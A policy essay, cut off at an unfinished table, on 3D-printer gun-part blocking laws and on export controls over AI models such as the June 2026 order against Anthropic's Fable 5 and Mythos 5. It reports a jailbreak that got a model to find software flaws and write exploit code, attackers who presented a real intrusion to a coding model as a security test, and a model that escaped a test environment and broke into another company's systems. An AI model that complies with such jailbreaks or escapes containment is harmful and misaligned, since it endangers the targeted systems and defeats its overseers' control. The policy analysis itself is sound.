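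Rules are much easier to enforce against a kit seller than against a file. The seller has an address, takes payments and ships parcels, and each kit makes only one gun. The rule also burdens lawful hobbyists less than a ban would, since they can still buy a kit after a background check. Enforcement is still necessary. In July 2026, New Jersey sued a Pennsylvania man whom it accuses of being one of the largest suppliers of ghost gun products, according to Law360's *New Jersey AG Targets Pa. Ghost Gun Kit Seller*.

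California has reported that its police are recovering fewer ghost guns, after a steep rise up to the early 2020s. The state banned the sale of unfinished frames without serial numbers in June 2022, and the federal rule took effect that August. In 2023 Los Angeles also settled a lawsuit against Polymer80, the best-known kit maker, which agreed to stop selling kits without serial numbers in California. Recoveries would fall after these measures if many users had depended on kits and did not look for a harder method.

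But gun violence across the United States also fell from its pandemic peak at the same time, so police probably had fewer crime guns of every kind to recover. California's gun death rate reached its lowest recorded level in 2024, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). Police may also have made fewer searches or changed how they classify guns. Some former kit buyers may have switched to kits with serial numbers, which would be a success for the rule, while others may have stolen guns or bought them illegally.

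A fall in ghost guns as a share of all recovered guns would be stronger evidence that kit laws work than a fall in their number, especially if states without such laws saw no similar change. National traces of ghost guns rose from about 19,000 in 2021 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, after the federal rule had begun, though more slowly than before. These figures suggest that the rule had a smaller effect than California's figures do. Kits bought earlier were still in circulation, and a gun may change hands for years before police find it.

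The kit rules probably explain part of California's fall, but the available figures cannot show how much. The rules' effect may shrink as printers improve, because someone who can no longer buy an unmarked frame can print one. Some of the increase in printed guns in Everytown's cities may come from people who have already switched from kits to printing.

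## Laws requiring 3D printers to refuse gun parts

In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could require new 3D printers to check every job and refuse to make gun parts. Neither requirement is in force yet, and both depend on experts showing that the technology works. Lawmakers turned to printers partly because bans on gun files are hard to enforce, while most people buy their printers from companies that want to keep selling in two of the largest American states.

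### New York's working group

New York's governor signed the rule into law on 27 May as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The statute, published by the New York State Senate as *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), defines a 3D printer to include any machine that makes an object from a digital design, whether by building it up or by removing material. The definition therefore covers the computer-controlled mills that factories use to cut metal.

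A "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" would have to examine each file before the printer could start. It would look for designs for guns, unfinished frames and receivers, other major components, and parts that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

The legislature left the details to a working group of experts in 3D printing, AI, gun regulation and other fields, which the state had to convene by 25 August 2026. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards, including safeguards against attempts to bypass the software. The state's criminal justice agency then has nine months to write rules, and the ban on selling printers without the software begins a year after that. If every step takes the full time allowed, the ban will start in about May 2029. But if the group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write any rules until the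 group changes its mind.

The agency may also build a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers and software developers. (Another part of the same act, in force since 25 August according to the New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect August 2026* (2026), restricts the distribution of such files to other people.)

The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), which contains the sales ban, lets only gunsmiths with both state and federal licences buy a printer that doesn't block gun parts, and the attorney general must approve each request. It does not exempt hospitals, schools or aircraft factories. Owners can keep using the printers they already have, but the ban has no exception for reselling them.

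The law sets a fine of $5,000 per "qualified product" for companies in the gun trade. The New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C / A. 10005--C* (2026) defines that term to include guns, ammunition, gun parts and gun files, but not printers. An ordinary electronics shop therefore seems to face only court orders, repayment of what it earned and lawsuits from people harmed by the sale.

### How California's bill changed

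California's bill, AB 2047, was originally much stricter. Starting in March 2029, the February version would have banned the sale of any printer not on a state list of approved models, according to Tom's Hardware's *California bill would restrict 3D printer sales to state-approved models* (2026). The state's Department of Justice would have certified the detection software.

By June the bill no longer required the department to certify the software, and manufacturers would instead declare that they had installed and tested it. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes a bill that still prescribed the technology in detail. The software had to recognise gun files commonly shared online, including modified versions, and receive regular updates. The department had to set acceptable error rates for blocking harmless objects and for letting gun parts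 through, but it could not require the software to catch everything.

Staff of another committee doubted that this was practical, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). They questioned whether the department had the expertise to write such standards, or even to judge standards written by others, and could not find any existing performance standards for gun-detection software.

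In August senators handed the central decision to ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, the department must check every three months from July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking gun parts. If a published standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements. The sales ban begins a year later. If ASTM has published no such standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

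The legislature passed this version on 31 August, and the Governor of California signed it on 26 September.

| | New York | California, June draft | California, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers | 3D printers |
| Who sets the standard | State agency, advised by experts | Department of Justice | Department of Justice, once ASTM has published a standard |
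| Sales ban begins | About May 2029, if blocking is feasible | December 2029 | One year after the state's requirements, so probably by July 2032 if at all |
| Main exemptions | Licensed gunsmiths | Gun makers, police, many industrial firms, prop studios | Printers used only for props in the entertainment industry |
| Penalties | Court orders, repayment, lawsuits; fines for gun companies | Up to $25,000 per violation; a crime to disable the software in order to make guns | None stated |

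The amendments removed the penalties along with the technical detail. The attorney general would probably have to enforce the ban through more general laws, such as the state's ban on unfair business practices. The amendments also removed the exemption for industrial firms, although the department may create new exemptions.

Owners can keep the printers they already have, but selling one second-hand could be illegal once the ban begins. The June draft let people resell printers they had bought before the state published its list, but the final text contains no such exception. News reports that existing machines are exempt, such as *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026), are correct for owners who keep their printers but may not hold for resale.

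Stevenson, in *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, suspects that senators knew the bill would not work and wanted ASTM to take the blame. A simpler explanation is that their own staff had warned them that the department might not be able to do the job. Whatever the motive, ASTM, a private body that California does not control, can now prevent the law from taking effect.

It is unclear whether ASTM will publish a standard. A later article on the trade site Fabbaloo, *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, calls one very unlikely. But Senate staff had been told in June to expect one a few months before September 2028, which would be early enough to start California's process.

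### What the software has to recognise

To print an object, the user starts with a digital model of its shape. A program called a slicer divides the model into thin horizontal layers and turns them into instructions for where the printer should move and how much plastic it should deposit. Opponents of the California bill compared printers to "hot glue guns on a motion platform". The instructions don't label an object as a gun part, and they use the same commands for a toy as for a pistol frame.

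The June draft described two places to put the check. One was the printer's firmware, its built-in software, which would have to work out the object's shape from thousands of small movements. The other was the slicer, which has the complete model and usually runs on a much more powerful computer. But a user could avoid the slicer's check by switching to another slicer, so the printer would have to reject instructions from any unapproved program, including the free, open-source slicers that many people use.

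The opponents argued that printers are not powerful enough to do the checking themselves, so manufacturers would have to inspect everyone's designs on remote servers. This objection is reasonable for checks in the firmware but weaker for checks in a slicer on a home computer, which could compare shapes without sending the design anywhere. However, neither law requires the checking to happen locally or limits what a company may do with the designs it receives.

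The most likely method for detecting gun parts is geometric search, which compares an object's shape, dimensions and structure with those in a library. In *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026), the engineering professor Solomon Diamond likens it to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photo. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that develops the technology, called it "mature" and ready for use on guns.

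Physna has a commercial interest in the laws. Its software may work well in other settings without being ready for blocking gun parts. An engineer who searches a catalogue for a similar bracket can choose from several near matches, but a printer must accept or refuse each job automatically, and some users will try to trick the check.

Many gun parts also resemble ordinary objects. Rory Mir of the digital rights group EFF gives the examples of pipes and an S-shaped wall hook, which could look like part of a device for converting a gun to automatic fire. Stricter software would catch more gun parts but also block more of these objects.

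Chultarsky's claim, as Lieb reports it, came without error rates, so it does not show how often the software would miss a gun part or refuse a harmless object. A rough calculation suggests how much these rates matter. Suppose the world's 3 million printers each did one job a week, or 156 million jobs a year, and 10,000 of those were attempts to print a gun part. Software that caught 90% of the attempts and wrongly refused one harmless job in a thousand would block 9,000 gun parts and about 156,000 other objects, or about 17 legitimate prints for every gun part.

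Wrongly refusing a print job does less damage than a false match in a search for child abuse images, because neither law requires companies to report refused jobs to the police. A hobbyist may lose only an evening, but the harm could be greater when a hospital needs a part for a patient. Neither law provides a way to appeal.

People who want to print guns can also alter a design until the software no longer recognises it, much as researchers altered pictures to evade Apple's image scanner. A gun part only has to work, so its designer has more freedom to change its shape than a counterfeiter of branded goods, who has to preserve the look of the original. One skilled person could publish an altered design for everyone else to use. Regular updates to the library would catch some of these designs, but only after someone had found them.

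Determined users could avoid the software. Hobbyists build printers from common components, and many machines run open-source firmware that anyone can change. Tom's Hardware notes that a bill in Washington State would have required blocking software that even "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat. A manufacturer could comply only by preventing owners from changing the software on their machines, and home-built printers would still lack that restriction. The two enacted laws are less ambitious. Neither makes disabling the software a crime in itself, though the states that passed them already ban making untraceable guns.

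### The case for making it harder

The software could serve its supporters' purpose even if it stopped only some people from printing guns. Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored the California bill, told senators about a San Jose teenager who was arrested with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in his bedroom. In another case, police searching the flat of a man on probation for domestic violence found a printer still running in a closet, along with loaded guns and 35 devices for converting weapons to automatic fire. Neither the teenager nor the man could have bought what he was making from a gun shop.

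Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes the laws as a bet that most would-be gun makers will give up if an ordinary printer refuses the job. This is plausible for a curious teenager who downloads a popular design, but less so for the people in Everytown's own examples. Someone who has made 27 guns has already put in a lot of time, and a dealer could buy an older printer or one from another state. The laws would probably prevent more first attempts than established operations.

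The fall in ghost guns after California restricted kits is the best support for the friction argument, though the kit rules probably explain only part of it. If some former kit buyers have switched to printers, blocking gun parts on those printers could preserve some of that decline, or it could just move people to the next easiest method.

The California Police Chiefs Association argued that the bill would stop guns before anyone could use them, without restricting the many lawful uses of printers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote it, compared it to other consumer protections that have to change with technology.

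Without waiting for a law, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, wrote to Creality, Flashforge and other leading brands asking them to install software that detects the shapes of common gun parts. Creality then stopped users from uploading gun files to its online service, according to Everytown. Some manufacturers have gone further and released firmware that blocks gun parts, as The Republic's *Gun safety advocates warn of a surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons* reports.

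These voluntary measures show that companies can ship blocking software, but how well it works is disputed. If the companies published how many print jobs their software refused, and how many of those were harmless, New York's working group would have real error rates to help settle the dispute.

### Objections from makers and manufacturers

The National Rifle Association and the American Civil Liberties Union's California branch, which seldom take the same side on a gun bill, opposed AB 2047. So did the repair company iFixit, the printer seller MatterHackers, and several aerospace firms and community workshops.

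Schneier (2026), in *3D Printer Surveillance*, accepts the aim of reducing gun violence but says New York's approach "just won’t work". He compares it to digital rights management, the software that publishers use to stop people copying music and films. In both cases, a company tries to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one thing its owner wants it to do. The comparison is persuasive about skilled users, but copy protection has discouraged some casual copying, so it does not prove that printer blocking would have no effect.

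The Association of 3D Printing, a trade group, supports both states' proposals but expects them to fail. Its chair, Bill Decker, called the legislation "more of a political statement than anything else" and told Lieb that criminals would alter their designs or print elsewhere.

Adafruit, which sells electronics to hobbyists and schools, argues that mandatory blocking would damage education and innovation while doing little to stop criminals, according to 3D Printing Industry. A school may use one printer for hundreds of different student designs, so it cannot check in advance which ones the software will reject. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* also lists libraries, hospitals and small businesses among those affected. Small manufacturers would have to pay for the software and testing, a cost that large companies could spread over many more machines.

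The laws could burden printer users in other states too. Tom's Hardware reports Adafruit's estimate that New York, California and Washington together have 20% of the American population. A manufacturer might find it cheaper to put the software in every printer than to make a separate version for those states, as American software companies once sold everyone the weak encryption they were allowed to export. Or it might stop selling printers in those three states.

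Critics also worry that the software could be used to block other objects. It could compare designs with a list of patented repair parts, or with the whistles that protesters printed for demonstrations against immigration enforcement. Barros Farrar reports that nobody currently plans to extend the blocking beyond guns. But a company legally required to update the list would already be able to add other items, and copyright owners would have an obvious reason to ask it to.

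Courts may have to decide whether a state can require such software. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought the bill raised few problems under the Second Amendment because it regulated sales of machines, not guns. They were less sure about free speech, and called a limiting device on a machine with many other uses "a new step". The California Rifle and Pistol Association disputes the Second Amendment point.

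### Why banknotes are easier

Supporters of printer blocking often point to colour copiers, many of which block the copying of money. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that some copiers detected banknotes by a pattern of five small circles that central banks had printed on them. Two years later Adobe acknowledged that its image editor, Photoshop, also detected banknotes, using software that a group of central banks had supplied and Adobe had adopted voluntarily.

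Colour copiers are general-purpose tools with a built-in restriction on copying banknotes, which most people never notice. Central banks deliberately put marks on the notes so that the copier does not have to determine whether an unfamiliar picture looks like money. These marks rarely occur by accident in family photos or office documents. A handful of companies made most colour copiers, and they had little reason to resist the restriction because few customers needed to copy banknotes. It does hinder artists and teachers who have a lawful reason to reproduce one, but central banks have rules for permitted reproductions.

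The effect on counterfeiting is harder to establish. The checks hinder someone who tries to copy a banknote on an office copier on impulse, but they did not end casual counterfeiting. By the mid-2010s the US Secret Service attributed more than half of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States to inkjet and laser printers, up from almost none in 1995. Home printers became much cheaper and better over those years, so counterfeiting might have grown even faster without the checks. The checks do not affect professional counterfeiters who use printing presses. Central banks make their work harder with special paper, raised ink and other security features.

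Almost none of the conditions that made the banknote checks easy apply to gun parts. No central authority issues gun designs, and designers have no reason to add a mark that would make a printer refuse them. The software must therefore judge a part by its shape, and gun parts share shapes with pipes and hooks. More companies make 3D printers than made copiers, and customers can also build their own.

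The closest equivalent would be a rule limited to exact or nearly exact copies of the most popular gun files. It would block few harmless objects and could still stop a teenager who prints the first design they find in a search. It would miss altered designs, but the broader laws would also miss many of those and would place a greater burden on everyone else.

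## Export controls on AI models and the comparison with encryption

Like gun parts, software for breaking into computers is hard to single out, because a spy and a security tester hired by a bank may use the same program. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control tools for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software". The main worry was companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

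Security researchers objected when the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015. The controls also covered the technology for developing intrusion software, so a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to send the company a working demonstration. A team responding to an attack might have had to wait weeks before sharing details with colleagues abroad. The department dropped its draft, and American negotiators went back to the other members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The department's final version, in October 2021, added an exception that lets companies send most of these tools to most countries without a licence, but kept tighter limits on sales to certain governments.

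### The 2025 rule on model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department put weights under export control for the first time. The new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at about their top speed would need almost four months to do that much. Eighteen close allies received preferential treatment, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

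The entry applied only to weights that a developer kept private. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that published weights were exempt because nobody can contain them once they are out. The exemption followed the usual treatment of published information. Oddly, this meant that a company needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in a country outside the favoured group, but not to publish them for anyone in the world to use.

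The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so when officials wanted to restrict a model in June 2026, they turned to other powers. The department did not formally remove 4E091 until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although many accounts call the May 2025 announcement a rescission.

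### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties for disobeying. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

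The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon who found a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same and gain access to the model's full hacking abilities.

The order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Online services seldom know their customers' citizenship, even if they know where those customers live. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. Anthropic therefore shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

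Such a ban would lock some engineers at American AI companies out of their own companies' best models, including people needed to run and repair those models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that it would lock out most engineers, because up to 70% of the technical staff at leading companies are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

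On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had first agreed to several conditions, including actively looking for security problems and dealing with them.

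### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government has not published the evidence behind the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that officials had acted on their own assessment of the dangers of the model spreading. He would not confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said they did not need to.

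Anthropic said it had tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including a Chinese model with publicly downloadable weights, identified the same flaws. It said every model it tested could also reproduce the code for exploiting one of the flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a few tasks, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. The company said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

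Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but an outside expert who read Amazon's report agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, called the government's response "way out of line" with the findings, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials may have been worried about more than the flaws described in the report. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using the same abilities. A small gap in those safeguards could reasonably make officials wonder whether there was a larger one. That might justify a short pause for testing, but it does not explain why they judged users' risk by nationality rather than, for example, criminal record.

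During the shutdown Anthropic trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also rejects more of lawful users' harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named the same centre when a member of Congress asked who in the department assessed such risks. If Anthropic has described the centre's view correctly, the original decision is harder to understand.

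### Is answering a query an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the Bureau tell a company that it needs a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

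The department has often used private letters of this kind, called "is-informed" letters, to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This order was new in its breadth. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but says there is no known precedent for using those grounds to restrict every foreigner in the world.

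It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the text goes to a server, which runs the model and sends back a reply. The weights stay on the server. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if the foreigners received no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since.

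For foreign nationals inside the United States, the department needed to show a deemed export, which requires the release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the Bureau's 2016 explanation that potential access to a technology does not count as release unless it reveals the technology. Someone using Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, design or source code.

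The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, access to it is not entirely separate from possession of it. But the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to source code. Distillation would also be a better reason to limit customers who send millions of questions than to ban a student who sends ten.

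Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has raised the narrower possibility that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. A model's explanation of a restricted chip design to someone in Beijing would then be an export. This theory fits the regulations better, but Lutnick's order covered entire models, regardless of what people asked them.

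Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown's lawyers take the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacks that power now. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

Anthropic's possible defences have weaknesses too. *Harvard Law Review* suggests that the exemption for published software might apply, but it is for material that people can freely pass on, and the public could use Fable 5 without being able to copy it.

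On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, so the company no longer needed most of what it had asked the court for. In the encryption cases, too, the government changed its rules before the courts had made a final ruling on whether they were lawful.

### What followed the order

An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary system of checks. Developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, and agree with officials which "trusted partners" should get it early. After the Anthropic order, companies had a stronger reason to take part. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not take part.

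OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards a wider release. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, assign staff to help with government tests and report serious jailbreaks quickly.

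Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. Rozenshtein called the order "a standardless export letter". When a Republican member asked about the Bureau's policies, Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that the Bureau take a middle course by publishing the technical abilities that concern it and applying the same temporary control to any model that has them.

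In July two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). They acted after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The Anthropic order would not have prevented that, because the model was still inside OpenAI.

The Bureau's next formal rule, in November, covered hardware again. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. The rule is meant to prevent companies from avoiding the chip controls by renting computers in a third country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues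 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

This rule applies to the chips, so the Bureau did not need to decide whether using a computer remotely is an export. It also finally deleted 4E091, the entry for model weights. The Bureau's claim that it can control access to a model therefore still depends on the reasoning behind a letter that Lutnick has withdrawn.

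### How close the substitutes came

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone may download, change and sell. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this and two other releases, from Rio de Janeiro's city government and a Japanese company, as responses to the order. The companies' advertising may well have been a response, but training and preparing a large model takes much longer than a day, so Z.ai must have done most of the work before Lutnick sent his letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser also give no test scores comparing GLM-5.2 with Fable 5.

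The article reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter lets software developers switch easily between models, so its customers are unusually likely to try a cheap alternative. Nearly all of the growth must have come before the order, since the article appeared less than three weeks after it. The figures show that foreign customers had alternatives, but not that the order caused them to switch.

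There is better evidence about Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American centre that had examined Fable 5's safeguards tested its hacking abilities together. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser component exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
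| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

A human expert would need about 20 hours for the network attack, so even one success in ten is a serious capability for a model anyone can download. Kimi K3 also scored 32% overall on the browser test, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never succeeded at the most damaging type of browser attack, while the leading closed models succeeded about half the time.

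The evaluators had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer would face refusals and monitoring, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal may find a weaker model that complies more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The gap in the table is therefore a better guide to what someone could do with stolen American weights or a universal jailbreak than to the choice most attackers face.

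### Where the encryption comparison holds

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer calls the history of encryption controls a "cautionary tale" and advises governments to be wary of any policy that depends on stopping the spread of software or model weights.

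The comparison is strongest for published model weights. Like the copies of PGP that spread in 1991, they can cross a border in seconds, and their developer cannot recall them. Vermeer adds that free-speech law made the controls on publishing encryption legally doubtful and could do the same for open AI models. The extension to AI models is less certain because the courts that protected source code stressed that programmers read it, whereas nobody reads billions of weights to learn the developer's ideas.

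A copied model is harder to run than PGP, which worked on an ordinary home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte per weight would fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips. A foreign government or a well-funded gang can rent that many chips, but most opportunistic users would have to rely on a company that runs the model for them, and a government could regulate that company.

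Making a competitive model is harder still. One programmer wrote PGP, while Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of training a leading model in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. They also report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such models. Chip controls can therefore target a chokepoint that encryption never had. But China, the main target of these controls, is also the country best able to supply a substitute.

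The models in the June order were even easier to control, because they ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners operated. Anthropic can see what customers do with its models and cut off their access, which a company selling encryption software in the 1990s could not do. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, which somewhat reduces their privacy. Anthropic can then close an attacker's account without affecting other customers, a much more precise restriction than a ban based on nationality.

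AI models can also do more direct harm than encryption, which can hide a crime or keep a message from an intelligence agency but does not carry out an attack. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding model to attack about thirty organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the detailed work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Vermeer expected AI to pose greater security risks than encryption, but in 2024 he still considered descriptions of the most catastrophic risks too vague to support a broad agreement between governments.

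Another difference is that AI models become outdated faster than ciphers, which makes delaying an adversary's access more valuable. A good cipher from the 1990s can still protect a message today, so an adversary needed to obtain one only once. An AI model from two years ago may be far worse at finding flaws than a current one, so an adversary who obtains an older model is still behind a defender who has a newer one.

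### The case for buying time

Supporters of export controls on AI models can accept that the controls will eventually fail. The encryption controls eventually failed too, but Vermeer thinks they very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world for a time. Similar rules might achieve more for AI because it has better chokepoints.

They can also point to nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Secrecy about bomb design helped, but Vermeer thinks controls on physical things, such as nuclear material and missiles, mattered more. Controls on advanced chips could play a similar role as long as dangerous models need those chips.

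The strongest argument for the controls is that defenders can use the delay to make lasting repairs. A model like Mythos 5 can search an operating system or a bank's software for flaws. If the software's maintainers get the model a few months before attackers have anything comparable, they can fix many of the flaws it finds. Those fixes still work when an equally capable open-weight model appears. The early encryption controls, by contrast, let intelligence agencies read messages for more years but did not make anyone permanently safer.

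On this view, the limited release of Mythos 5 to organisations that run important systems was more sensible than the order that interrupted it. The results for Kimi K3 suggest that such a head start can exist. Its value depends on how quickly people install repairs. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and many servers kept their export-grade encryption for fifteen years after the law stopped requiring it.

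### The case that controls will fail

Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the United States has already tried denying China access to chips. It has tightened its controls on sales since 2022, and Chinese models have still come closer to the best American ones. They think the pressure pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper and more open models. This is possible, but a narrowing gap does not show that the controls had no effect. It might have narrowed faster if Chinese developers had been able to buy all the chips they wanted.

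Their second argument concerns trust. A foreign hospital or bank that builds its systems around an American model now knows that one letter can shut the model off overnight. France's president warned that European governments could not build on such models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny them in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Russia revived its system, and China built one. AI customers can switch much more cheaply by downloading an open-weight model.

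Controls also have trouble keeping up with technical progress. Improvements in training methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, according to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, developers could match it with about an eighth as many. A fixed threshold like the one in 4E091 would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. If officials kept lowering it, they would control more and more ordinary research.

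A ban on foreign nationals is particularly weak against a determined actor, who can lie about their identity or use someone else's account. The group that misused Anthropic's coding model in 2025 used ordinary commercial accounts and got the model to help by presenting the attack as a security test. Honest foreigners, including those who defend hospitals and power grids in allied countries, are the most likely to obey the ban.

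These objections are stronger against the June order than against chip controls or a short, limited release. The order lasted 18 days and stopped every lawful customer from using the two models. Weaker models that could reproduce Amazon's findings remained available throughout, and there is no public evidence that the order prevented an attack.

In July the administration was reportedly also considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a statement supporting open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, made the opposite case in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake. But a US ban on downloading Kimi K3 would affect American security companies that obey the law, while a hacker abroad who already had a copy could keep using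 it.

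## What the cases share, and when a restriction is justified

In nearly every case so far, a government regulated the companies that supply a tool to everyone to try to reach the few people who misuse it. The table compares the results. "No data" means nobody has published useful evidence, and "too new" means the rule has not yet taken effect.

| Case | Ease of copying | Chokepoint | Substitutes | Who was stopped | Who was missed | Cost to lawful users | Outcome so far |
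|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
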